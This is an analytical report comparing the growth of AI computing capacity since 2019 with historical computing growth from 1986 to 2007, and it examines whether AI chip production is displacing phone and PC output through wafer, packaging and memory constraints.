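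The starting date makes the trend look somewhat steeper. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend line, and including them would probably lower the estimated growth in chip numbers. Colossus in March 2025 had a little over 50 times the performance of Summit, the leader in early 2019. That is growth of about 1.9x a year between the two record holders, compared with 2.5x a year for the trend.

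The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the largest machines can grow faster or slower than the total stock. The record for a single machine rises faster than the stock if companies put a larger share of their chips at one site, but does not change if they build more sites of the same size.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has grown by 3.3x a year since August 2024, with a range of 2.3x to 5.1x when errors in the data are simulated. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the record rose from 200,000 to 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5x. The world's operating stock of AI computing capacity grew about 2.9x over the same year, assuming that chips take three months to install. But Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2, which is planned to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents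 in mid-2026, until the second half of 2027. The record would then barely grow for a year or more while the world's stock kept growing.

### How much of the growth better technology supplies

Epoch AI's price-performance data include quarterly spending, so the growth of AI chip purchases can be split directly into growth in spending and improvement in price-performance. In 2025 dollars, buyers of the chips covered by the data spent about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025.

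| Growth factor | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.10 | 1.63 | 2.25 |
| Price-performance | 1.23 | 1.91 | 1.53 |
| Capacity bought | 3.81 | 3.12 | 3.44 |

Higher spending accounts for about 65% of the growth over the two years, in log terms. Buyers bought almost 12 times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2023. If they had kept spending $39 billion a year, they would have bought only 2.4 times as much.

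Higher spending accounted for about 85% of the growth in purchased computing capacity in 2024 but only 43% in 2025, when Blackwell chips sharply raised price-performance. Purchased capacity therefore kept growing about threefold a year even though spending growth fell by more than half in log terms.

The 3.12x growth for 2025 is higher than the 2.7x in Epoch AI's sales records because the units differ. The GB300's 4-bit circuits are about 1.5 times as fast as those in the GB200, an earlier Blackwell chip, but its 8-bit speed is about the same. If the GB300 is counted only at its 8-bit speed, price-performance rose about 1.7x in 2025 and capacity rose about 2.7x, as in the sales records. Spending and price-performance then contributed about equally to the growth in capacity.

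The spending figures are the most reliable of the three because they are based largely on Nvidia's published revenue. An error in an estimated chip price changes price-performance and capacity by the same proportion but doesn't affect spending.

The same calculation is harder for 1986 to 2007 because estimates of price-performance differ widely. General-purpose capacity grew 1.61x a year in Hilbert and López's inventory, while Nordhaus's rates of price-performance growth average about 1.95x a year over the period. Dividing 1.61 by 1.95 gives 0.83, which would mean that the world cut its real spending on computers by 17% a year, or 98% in total. That cannot be right, because PCs spread around the world during those decades.

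Part of the conflict probably comes from the choice of machines and tests. Nordhaus compared selected models, largely on newer test programs, while the inventory covers everything people owned and uses Dhrystone throughout. Other price indexes fell more slowly. Nordhaus lists two academic studies of PC prices in the 1990s that imply price-performance grew 1.45x to 1.47x a year, and an official US index for PCs from 1990 to 2004 that implies 1.33x. He argues that the official indexes understate progress in computing because they track components and features rather than performance. Much of a PC's price also pays for things other than computation. In late 2005, for example, the processor in one $809 Dell cost $218.

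The next table applies each rate to the whole period from 1986 to 2007, although the academic and official indexes cover only part of it.

| | Capacity | Price-performance | Implied real spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2007, Nordhaus | 1.61 | 1.95 | 0.83 |
| 1986–2007, academic PC indexes | 1.61 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| 1986–2007, official US PC index | 1.61 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 | 3.44 | 1.53 | 2.25 |

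The academic indexes give the most believable result, an eightfold rise in real spending on general-purpose computers over 21 years. The official index implies a rise of more than fiftyfold, which seems too high. Real spending on these computers therefore probably grew by 10% a year or somewhat more, while spending on AI chips grew by about 125% a year, four to eight times as fast in log terms.

The comparison is between a two-year boom and a 21-year average, and between the price of an AI chip and that of a complete computer. The gap is smaller over a longer period, but it remains, since the cost of the leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9x a year over six years. The price-performance of AI chips has improved about as fast as that of PCs in the academic studies, and more slowly than that of computers by Nordhaus's measure. If spending stayed flat, the amount of AI capacity bought would grow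 by about 1.5x a year, slightly less than the world's general-purpose capacity grew between 1986 and 2007.

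## The growth rates on a common scale

The estimates of AI compute and of older computing differ in period, coverage and unit, but each gives a yearly growth factor, which can be converted to a doubling time and a log growth rate. The table below lists the estimates from fastest to slowest growth.

| Series | Period | Unit | Growth factor per year | Doubling time (months) | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
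| AI chips, additions | 2022–2025 | H100-equivalents | 3.3 | 7.0 | 1.19 |
| AI chips, additions | Since 2024 | H100-equivalents | 2.5 | 9.1 | 0.92 |
| Nvidia AI chips, stock | 2019–2024 | FLOP/s, 16-bit | 2.3 | 10.0 | 0.83 |
| Graphics chips, stock | 1986–2007 | MIPS | At least 2.07 | At most 11.4 | At least 0.73 |
| Application-specific capacity | 1986–2007 | MIPS | 1.86 | 13.4 | 0.62 |
| TOP500 total | 1993–2013 | FLOP/s, 64-bit | 1.84 | 13.6 | 0.61 |
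| General-purpose and application-specific combined | 1986–2007 | MIPS | 1.81 | 14.0 | 0.59 |
| General-purpose capacity | 1986–2007 | MIPS | 1.61 | 17.5 | 0.48 |
| Moore's law | Since the 1970s | Transistors per chip | 1.41 | 24.0 | 0.35 |

Dividing one log growth rate by another shows how many times as fast AI compute has grown.

| AI growth factor | Relative to general-purpose | Relative to application-specific | Relative to combined | Relative to Moore's law |
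|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

AI compute has grown 1.3 to 3.4 times as fast as the older series, depending nearly as much on the choice of AI rate as on the choice of historical series. The 3.3x rate includes the buying surge of 2023, and its 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x means AI compute has grown 2.1 to 3.0 times as fast as general-purpose computing. The margin is smallest over graphics chips. The table gives only their minimum growth, so AI compute has grown at most 1.6 times as fast as they have if its rate is 3.3x a year, and at most 1.1 times as fast if its rate is 2.3x.

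### Number formats

In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The number of operations per second this represents depends on the number format. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's specifications for the same version of the chip list about 989 trillion in 16-bit and 67 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which does not use the matrix circuits. (The Chip Letter's lower ratings are for a slower version.)

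| Format | One H100, FLOP/s | 15 million H100s, FLOP/s | Multiple of the 2007 world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 × 10²² | 150 |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10²² | 75 |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 5 |

The 8-bit total is about 30 times the 32-bit total. AI chips therefore appear to have 150 times the capacity of all the world's computers in 2007 if the 8-bit total is used, but only 5 times if the 32-bit total is used. The conversion from MIPS adds further uncertainty.

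The choice of number format affects the growth rate of computing capacity less than its level, as long as chips' speeds in different formats rise at similar rates. Speeds in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic have done so since 2022. Nearly every chip in Epoch AI's sales table, from Nvidia's A100 to its B300, does 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so measuring capacity in 8-bit rather than 16-bit operations has almost no effect on the 3.3x growth rate.

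Other formats give different results. The next table combines Epoch AI's data on the number of chips Nvidia sold with Nvidia's speed ratings. The first column of figures shows the average yearly growth factor in quarterly sales over three years, and the second covers only the last of those years.

| Measure of Nvidia's sales | Q3 2022 to Q3 2025, per year | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.7 | 0.97 |
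| Ordinary 32-bit capacity | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 8-bit or 16-bit capacity | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 4-bit capacity for Blackwell, 8-bit for older chips | 4.3 | 7.2 |

Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips in the third quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024, but their total capacity grew by a fifth in one number format, nearly threefold in another and sevenfold in a third. Blackwell chips are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic but only about 1.2 times as fast in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, because Nvidia used most of the added circuitry for matrix calculations. The bottom row is the least certain because it excludes the A100's 4-bit integer mode. Including that mode would lower the three-year figure from 4.3x to 3.5x.

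In log terms, growth in ordinary 32-bit capacity was 82% of growth in 8-bit capacity over the three years. The remaining 18% came from specialized matrix circuits and the short numbers they work with. The 32-bit capacity still grew 2.6x a year, twice as fast as general-purpose capacity grew between 1986 and 2007 and 1.5 times as fast as application-specific capacity did.

Shorter number formats account for more of the growth over a longer period. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 had matrix circuits for 16-bit numbers but not for 8-bit ones. From the V100 to the B200 of 2024, 16-bit speed rose 20-fold, or 1.53x a year. If each chip is rated by its fastest format of at least 8 bits, speed rose 40-fold, or 1.69x a year. Shorter formats thus supplied about a fifth of the growth in speed per chip. The 2.3x annual growth in the stock of Nvidia computing power excludes this gain because it uses only 16-bit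 ratings. With 8-bit ratings, the stock would have grown about 2.6x a year.

AI developers can reply that they do use the shorter formats. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors that would spoil many engineering calculations, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers can do up to twice as much AI work. However, Epoch AI found that earlier number formats took three to four years to come into wide use. The 4-bit row therefore includes speed that many buyers of Blackwell chips were not yet using in 2025.

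The 8-bit rate better reflects how much AI work the chips can do, but the 32-bit rate is better suited to a comparison with 1986 to 2007, because the graphics chips of 2007 worked mainly with 32-bit numbers. Training a network with shorter numbers is also partly a software achievement, and Hilbert and López had to leave such achievements out of their figures. However, the 32-bit rate understates how much the hardware has improved, because chip designers stopped giving priority to 32-bit arithmetic.

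### A small base

Young technologies can grow fast because they start from a tiny stock, so a stricter test is to compare AI chips with graphics chips, games consoles and phones at a similar stage. The published data give only minimum growth rates for the other three.

According to Hilbert and López, microcontrollers provided most of the world's computing capacity until the mid-1990s, when graphics chips took over. If "most" means more than half, graphics chips had at most 6.9 × 10⁹ MIPS in 1993. If they had at least half of the world total by 2000, their capacity was at least 9 × 10¹¹ MIPS. Under these assumptions, their capacity grew at least 130-fold in seven years, or 2.0x a year.

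The true rate could have been much higher. If graphics chips had 1% to 1.6% of the world's computing capacity in 1993, their capacity grew 3.3x a year over those seven years. A starting share that small is plausible because 3D graphics cards became common in home PCs only later in the decade. The inventory is therefore consistent with graphics chips once having grown as fast as AI chips have since 2022.

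The capacity of games consoles and phones probably grew by less than 3.3x a year. PCs had 86% of general-purpose capacity in 2000, which leaves at most 14% for consoles. By 2007 consoles had 25% of a much larger total, so their capacity grew by at least 1.7x a year. The same reasoning gives at least 1.4x for phones and handheld organizers. Consoles could have grown 3.3x a year only if they had just 0.13% of general-purpose capacity in 2000, or 3.8 × 10⁸ MIPS. PlayStations alone had more than that, since Sony had sold tens of millions and each ran at about 30 MIPS.

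Electronic computing itself grew from the smallest base of all. DeLong starts from 1946, when ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, could do 5,000 operations per second. By 1986 the world's general-purpose computers could do 3 × 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which is growth of about 1.86x a year for 40 years. A tenfold error in the starting figure would change that rate by only about 6%. Growth may have been much faster in some of the early years, but capacity did not triple every year for decades, even though it started from almost nothing.

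A small base doesn't seem to fully explain AI's growth, which has slowed only a little as the stock has grown. The known stock rose roughly sixtyfold between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that it still tripled in 2025. The computing capacity of graphics chips also kept growing after it had become the largest part of the world's total, and it roughly doubled every year between 2000 and 2007.

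### How long the growth has lasted

Application-specific capacity rose about 440,000-fold between 1986 and 2007. AI compute would take 11 years to grow by the same factor at 3.3x a year, 14 years at 2.5x, or 16 years at 2.3x.

Usable records of AI chips cover only about seven years. The total compute of Nvidia AI chips grew roughly 150-fold between the start of 2019 and the end of 2024, to about 4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of all AI compute at over 60%. If Nvidia accounted for 60% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, its total would have tripled that year and grown about 440-fold over the seven years. The rise in application-specific capacity was a thousand times larger.

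The inventory covers seven-year periods, so its growth rates can be compared with Nvidia's over the same length of time. General-purpose capacity rose 66-fold in its fastest period, 1993 to 2000, and application-specific capacity rose about 125-fold from 2000 to 2007. Nvidia's 440-fold rise is larger than both, but it works out to 2.4x per year against 2.0x for application-specific capacity, so its log growth rate is only about 25% higher. Most of the apparent gap between AI and older computing therefore disappears when AI is compared with the fastest-growing older category over an equal period.

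Whether AI can match the full 21-year rise depends largely on spending. Suppose the stock must grow another thousandfold from the end of 2025 and the computing capacity a dollar buys grows 1.5x a year. At 2.5x a year, the stock would take seven and a half years to grow that much. A dollar would then buy about 21 times as much computing capacity, so yearly spending on chips would have to rise about 47-fold, from $196 billion in 2025 to over $9 trillion. At 3.3x a year, the growth would take less than six years, but yearly spending would have to reach nearly $19 trillion because prices would have less time to fall.

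Epoch AI expects all capital spending on AI, including data centers, to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It argues that leading AI developers could not keep quadrupling their compute every year for long unless AI itself greatly accelerated economic growth. Even if spending stayed level, the stock of AI compute would keep growing for years. General-purpose computing was able to keep growing for two decades partly because it did not depend on such rapid increases in spending, which probably rose by only about 10% a year in real terms.

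### The effect on the world total

If *s* is AI's share of the world's computing capacity at the start of a year, the growth factor of the total is

$$g_{\text{world}} = s \times g_{\text{AI}} + (1-s) \times g_{\text{other}}$$

and the share AI needs for the total to grow by a chosen factor is

$$s = \frac{g_{\text{world}} - g_{\text{other}}}{g_{\text{AI}} - g_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose AI capacity grows 2.5x in a year and all other capacity grows 25%. For the total to grow 61%, AI must make up (1.61 − 1.25) / (2.5 − 1.25), or 29%, of world capacity at the start of the year. That share must be 45% for the total to grow 81%, the annual growth rate of general-purpose and application-specific capacity combined. The next table shows how these thresholds change with the growth rates.

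| AI growth factor | Growth of other capacity | AI share needed for 61% | AI share needed for 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 25% | 18% | 27% |
| 2.5 | 25% | 29% | 45% |
| 2.3 | 25% | 34% | 53% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 34% | 49% |
| 2.5 | 41% | 18% | 37% |

These thresholds are close together in time. If AI capacity grows 2.5x a year and all other capacity grows 1.25x, the ratio of AI to other capacity doubles every year. From a share of 15%, AI would reach 26% after one year and 41% after two. The world total would grow 44% in the first year, 58% in the second and 77% in the third.

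### AI's share of data center capacity

AI's share is highest in counts that cover only data center equipment, such as CAICT's. Its 2021 edition implies an AI share of 25% for 2020. *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (CAICT, 2025) gives a share of 63% for 2023, up 13 percentage points from a year earlier.

AI therefore started 2023 with about half of the capacity CAICT counts, above both the 29% and 45% thresholds. But total capacity grew only 54% that year. AI capacity grew 94% by CAICT's count, rather than the 150% assumed in the thresholds, and other capacity grew about 14%. At those rates, AI would have needed a starting share of 58% for total capacity to grow 61%, and 84% for it to grow 81%.

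CAICT's growth rate for AI is much lower than the 3.1x that Epoch AI's records suggest for the same year once they are corrected for chips sold before 2022. If AI had made up half of CAICT's total and then grown 3.1x, the total would have more than doubled. So even when AI's share is known, the conclusion depends on whose count of AI capacity is right.

The consulting firm Frost & Sullivan extends the series to 2024 in *行業概覽*, the industry chapter of a draft Hong Kong listing document. AI accounts for 68% of that year's total. Frost & Sullivan's total for 2023 is identical to CAICT's, and its AI figure equals CAICT's AI and supercomputing figures combined, so its data do not independently confirm CAICT's.

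On Frost & Sullivan's figures, total capacity grew 70% in 2024, faster than the 61% of the past but slower than the 81%. Part of this growth looks doubtful. Ordinary server capacity supposedly grew 53% that year, after growing 15% to 19% in each of the previous three years, and in China it grew only 21%. If ordinary capacity had grown 20% worldwide, the total would have grown 58%. The jump also raises Frost & Sullivan's average growth for ordinary servers from 17% a year between 2020 and 2023 to 25% a year between 2020 and 2024.

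### AI's share of all computing

Including consumer devices lowers AI's share, but how much depends heavily on the number format. AI Impacts estimated that all GPUs and TPUs had about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in early 2023, mostly in 32-bit arithmetic. The AI chips at that time were equivalent to about 0.7 million H100s, or 1% to 2% of that total in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Rating only the AI chips by their 16-bit matrix circuits raises their share to about 15%, but this overstates it because many gaming cards have such circuits too. If AI capacity grew by a factor of 3.1 and all other capacity by 25%, the world total would have grown between 27% and 53% in 2023, depending on AI's share, which is still below the old growth rate of 61%.

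By the end of 2025, AI chips had reached a combined capacity of 20 million H100-equivalents, or at most 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If other computing had grown 25% a year from the AI Impacts total, AI's share of world capacity would be at most about 15%, or 34% using the low AI Impacts estimate. With a 15% share, world capacity could grow by up to 44% in 2026, though the real figure would probably be lower because AI capacity grows more slowly in 32-bit than in 8-bit arithmetic.

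AI's share is far larger when measured in 8-bit operations. The same 20 million H100-equivalents can do 4 × 10²² of these per second, four times DeLong's guess of 10²² for all the world's computers. If that guess is about right for everything except AI chips, AI has 80% of the total, and world capacity would more than double in 2026.

DeLong's guess is only about one trillion operations per second per person, which may be too low. Apple rates the AI circuits in its 2020 iPhones at 11 trillion operations per second. Four billion phones averaging that speed would have slightly more capacity than all the AI chips, although many phones are slower. AI's share falls below 45% if other devices have more than 4.9 × 10²² operations per second, and below 29% if they have more than about 10²³, ten times DeLong's guess.

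Measured in 8-bit operations, AI compute is probably large enough for the world total to grow at least as fast as general-purpose capacity did between 1986 and 2007, and may be large enough for it to match the old combined rate. Measured in 32-bit operations, AI compute is probably not large enough.

Once AI makes up nearly all of the world's computing capacity, the total grows at about the same rate as AI capacity. The available forecasts show that rate falling. CAICT expects total capacity to exceed 16,000 EFLOPS by 2030, over 90% of it for AI, which would require the total to grow about 42% a year from 2023. Frost & Sullivan expects AI capacity to grow 48% a year between 2024 and 2029 and total capacity to grow 41%. Both forecasts cover only data center equipment, and in both, the total grows more slowly than the capacity of the world's general-purpose computers did between 1986 and 2007.

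## Chip factory evidence: new output or output taken from other devices

The same few companies' factories make AI chips and many of the processors and memory chips in phones, PCs and servers. Factory data give some evidence on whether these factories expanded to make AI chips or made less of something else, and the answer differs for processors and memory.

### From silicon wafers to computing capacity

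Chip factories work on wafers, thin silicon discs usually 300 millimeters across, and cut each finished wafer into separate chips. The most advanced manufacturing processes, such as 5 nm and 3 nm, fit the most transistors into a given area. Packaging joins pieces of silicon into a working chip. Nearly all high-end AI chips use CoWoS, a packaging method developed by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that it can fetch data faster.

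The AI computing capacity that factories make in a year is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{AI capacity made} = \text{wafers processed} \times \text{AI's share of wafers} \times \text{capacity per wafer}$$

More wafers mean more factory output. A larger AI share reallocates output to AI but does not necessarily leave less for anyone else. Capacity per wafer rises when chips improve or fewer are defective.

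### How fast wafer production grows

World wafer capacity grows slowly compared with AI compute. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, expects capacity for 300 mm wafers to grow 7% a year from the end of 2024, to 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028. It also expects capacity for processes of 7 nm and below to grow about 14% a year. In June 2024, SEMI (2024) expected capacity at 5 nm and below to grow by 13% that year, mainly because of generative AI.

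Output can grow faster than capacity if factories fill idle production lines. Epoch AI estimates the output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by a typical wafer price, about $20,000 for 3 nm and $17,500 for 5 nm, then scaling up to include TSMC's competitors. The quarterly estimates add up to 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a rise of 53%. Epoch's estimates for TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

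Much of that 53% probably did not come from new factory space. TSMC's total shipments grew only 16%, from the equivalent of 12.9 million 300 mm wafers in 2024 to 15.0 million in 2025, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). Advanced wafers therefore became a larger share of its output. The calculation also assumes constant prices, so it would count any price increase as extra wafers.

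### AI's share of wafers, packaging and memory

In 2025, the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 10% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, up from 7.1% in 2024. Epoch AI calculated these shares from its chip sales estimates, the size of each chip and the proportion of chips that work. It counted wafers when they were finished, about ten weeks before the chips were sold, and included chips that were still in a warehouse at the end of the year.

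The four companies take most of the supply of the other two components. They used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025. Their share of HBM by value rose from about 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, while the HBM market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI puts the 2025 share of advanced wafers at 12%, partly because it compares AI chips with wafers made several months earlier, when total output was lower. The number of AI wafers is similar in both analyses, at about 380,000 to 400,000. Neither figure covers all AI hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, as well as the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centers need.

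AI's share of 3 nm wafers alone is rising much faster. SemiAnalysis put it at just under 60% of TSMC's output in 2026 and projected 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. These figures aren't comparable with the 10%, since they exclude 5 nm wafers and may count more kinds of AI-related chips. But if AI had used 60% of the 3 nm wafers made in 2025, those wafers alone would have been about 22% of that year's combined 3 nm and 5 nm output, so AI's combined share has probably at least doubled.

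### Where the growth of 2025 came from

Sales of AI computing capacity grew 2.7x between 2024 and 2025. Advanced wafer output grew 1.53x and AI's share of that output grew 1.41x, so the number of AI wafers grew about 2.2x. The remaining 1.25x must have come from growth in capacity per wafer.

That last number is plausible. Nvidia's B200 has 2.53 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but uses two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the H100's single piece, so its speed per piece is about 1.27 times the H100's.

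The table below shows how the split changes with the assumptions. The percentages are shares of the growth in log terms and may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Assumption | More wafers | Larger AI share | More capacity per wafer | AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.53x (43%) | 1.41x (34%) | 1.25x (22%) | 2.7x |
| AI's 2025 share was 12% | 1.53x (43%) | 1.69x (53%) | 1.04x (4%) | 2.7x |
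| Wafer prices rose 10% | 1.40x (34%) | 1.55x (44%) | 1.25x (22%) | 2.7x |
| AI capacity made grew 3.3x | 1.53x (36%) | 1.41x (29%) | 1.53x (35%) | 3.3x |
| All 300 mm wafers, growing 7% | 1.07x (7%) | 2.02x (71%) | 1.25x (22%) | 2.7x |

The 3.3x row allows for chips that factories had made but designers had not yet sold. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025, so the computing capacity produced probably grew faster than the capacity sold.

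The result depends most on which wafers count as the common pool. Higher output supplied roughly 35% to 45% of AI's growth if the pool includes only advanced wafers, but only 7% if it includes all 300 mm wafers. The second share is smaller because the industry as a whole expanded slowly while production shifted toward advanced processes. It understates new output in one respect, since an advanced wafer takes more equipment and processing steps than an older one, but it shows that little of AI's growth came from a larger chip industry.

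### A rising share without a loss

Other customers received more advanced wafers in 2025 than in 2024, even though AI's share grew. Excluding AI's wafers, the total rose almost 50%, from about 2.3 million to 3.4 million. AI took only about 15% of the additional wafers. Other customers might have bought more without AI, but they did not face a processor shortage like the later memory shortage. Epoch AI also concludes that packaging and memory, rather than advanced wafers, probably limited AI chip production in 2024 and 2025.

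Packaging capacity was mostly new, too. Nvidia's wafer counts and its share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity imply that the total grew from about 350,000 wafers in 2024 to 640,000 in 2025. Phones and PCs hardly use CoWoS, so most of this expansion would have had no customers without AI. AI chips took 98% to 99% of the capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, then 83% to 86% as TSMC expanded it.

### TSMC's revenue from phones and high-performance computing

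TSMC's revenue has shifted from phones to what the company calls high-performance computing (HPC). Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2026) also gives the figures for 2025, and TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives those for the second quarter of 2026.

| Share of TSMC's revenue | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Q2 2026 |
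|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 33% | 41% | 51% | 58% | 66% |
| Smartphones | 48% | 39% | 35% | 29% | 22% |

TSMC's HPC category is much wider than AI. It includes PCs, tablets, games consoles, servers and base stations, and TSMC attributes part of the category's growth in 2025 to PC upgrades and new consoles.

Revenue shares also exaggerate AI's use of factory space. By Epoch AI's estimates, the four AI chip designers bought about $7.0 billion of logic wafers and $8.3 billion of packaging in 2025, which together equal 13% of TSMC's $122 billion in revenue, or about a fifth of its HPC revenue. But they bought only about 380,000 wafers, 2.5% of the 15 million that TSMC shipped. The shares differ because a 3 nm wafer costs several times as much as one made with an old process, and because packaging adds revenue but no logic wafers. In late 2025, packaging was approaching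 10% of TSMC's revenue, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

TSMC's smartphone revenue grew 11% in 2025 even as its share of total revenue fell, while HPC revenue grew 48%, according to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's results. MacRumors' *Rise of AI Is Corroding Apple's Influence Over TSMC* (2026) puts Apple's spending at TSMC at $24 billion in 2025, up from $2 billion in 2014. Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers combined.

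TSMC's phone revenue stopped growing in 2026. It averaged about $8.8 billion a quarter in 2025. The company's forecast for the first quarter of 2026 and its reported growth in the second quarter imply second-quarter phone revenue of $8.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

Phone makers may have ordered fewer wafers because they could not get affordable memory, not because AI companies outbid them for processors. SemiAnalysis calls phones a "release valve" because high memory prices reduce phone sales, which frees wafers that TSMC can use for AI chips. That transfer alone would not count as AI displacing phone production, but AI's demand for memory is a large part of the reason phone sales fell.

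Design choices also affect who uses a process. SemiAnalysis' *Apple-TSMC* attributes Apple's falling share of TSMC's next processes partly to A16, which TSMC designed mainly for high-performance computing. Phone chips will not use it. The report projects that Apple's share will recover to 67% on the following process, A14. On that view, Apple's reduced share is temporary, and its lower use of A16 isn't evidence that AI companies have forced it out.

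### How AI competes for memory

HBM competes with ordinary memory for factory space. Both are forms of DRAM, the fast working memory of computers, and the same three main companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make both on similar wafers. HBM also needs more silicon to hold the same amount of data, because its chips need room for vertical connections and a defect in one layer can ruin a whole stack. Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's recent chips, takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, the ordinary memory of PCs and servers.

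Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM. At a three-to-one ratio, the same wafers could have produced about 860 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for more than a hundred phones with 8 gigabytes each. AI data centers also buy ordinary DRAM for their servers and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, so HBM is only part of their memory demand.

AI companies' use of HBM reached 97% of world supply in the last quarter of 2025, at about the time a general memory shortage began. In December 2026, IDC estimated that AI orders and long-term supply agreements took up about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

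In October 2026, IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that memory costs had risen about 350% since the previous year, to roughly 4.5 times their earlier level. Costs had been rising by 50% to 100% a quarter, but the increase slowed to a low double-digit percentage in the third quarter.

### Fewer phones and PCs

IDC lowered its forecasts for 2026 phone shipments as memory prices rose. *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) lists the forecasts up to August. The December figure is from Gangwar.

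| Date of IDC's forecast | Expected change in phone shipments in 2026 |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% |
| February 2026 | −12.9% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% |

A 14% fall leaves shipments at 1.09 billion phones, compared with about 1.27 billion in 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). A 0.9% fall would have left 1.26 billion. The gap of about 166 million phones is a rough measure of how much the market lost after November 2025. It may understate the shortage's full effect, because the shortage had already begun when IDC made the first of these forecasts.

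Making the memory for 166 million phones, at 8 gigabytes each, would take about as much wafer area as making the HBM for 1.5 million B300s. Those B300s would provide almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about as much AI capacity as all the tracked designers added in the third quarter of 2025. One quarter's AI chips at that rate can therefore use enough memory production to account for the whole shortfall in phones.

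The slight improvement between August and December may reflect phone makers moving some production earlier rather than better supply. IDC noted that some had raised production plans because they expected components to become scarcer in 2027. Shipments fell 22% in the third quarter, the largest quarterly fall on record. IDC expects shipments to fall to 953 million in 2027.

Buyers of the cheapest phones have lost the most. Memory makes up a larger share of a cheap phone's cost, and its maker has little profit to absorb a rise in memory prices. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, IDC, 2026) reports that companies shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, and that shipments of these phones fell by almost 60% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. It forecasts that iPhone shipments will fall by 1.3% in 2026, compared with 24.3%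 for Android phones.

Total spending on phones is still rising, because IDC expects the average price to rise 28.7% in 2026, more than enough to offset the fall in units. This is what one would expect from a supply shortage, whereas a loss of interest in new phones would have lowered both total spending and the number of phones sold.

PC sales are falling at a similar pace. IDC expects shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026, to 255 million. It forecasts a further 11.2% fall in 2027, according to Hunt (2026) in *Think PC prices are bad now?*. Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, finds that the memory shortage has also affected companies that design phone processors, even though the processors themselves are not scarce.

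### Other causes of the shortage

The chip industry had recently slowed its expansion when AI demand rose. In March 2023, SEMI (2023) expected capacity to grow more slowly that year because demand for memory and processors was weak. A memory factory takes years to build and equip, so companies that invest cautiously in a slump can have too little capacity when demand recovers.

The remaining capacity also produces less than its wafer count would suggest. In June 2026, SEMI (2026) attributed slow growth in effective memory capacity to complex new processes, including those for HBM, DRAM and flash. Production lines produce less while companies convert them, and some of these conversions would have happened without AI.

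Memory makers have also benefited from scarcity. *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028* (Amir, 2026) reports rising profits at Samsung alongside the warning. Rising profits alone do not show that memory companies are holding back supply, but they give the companies less reason to hurry than their customers have.

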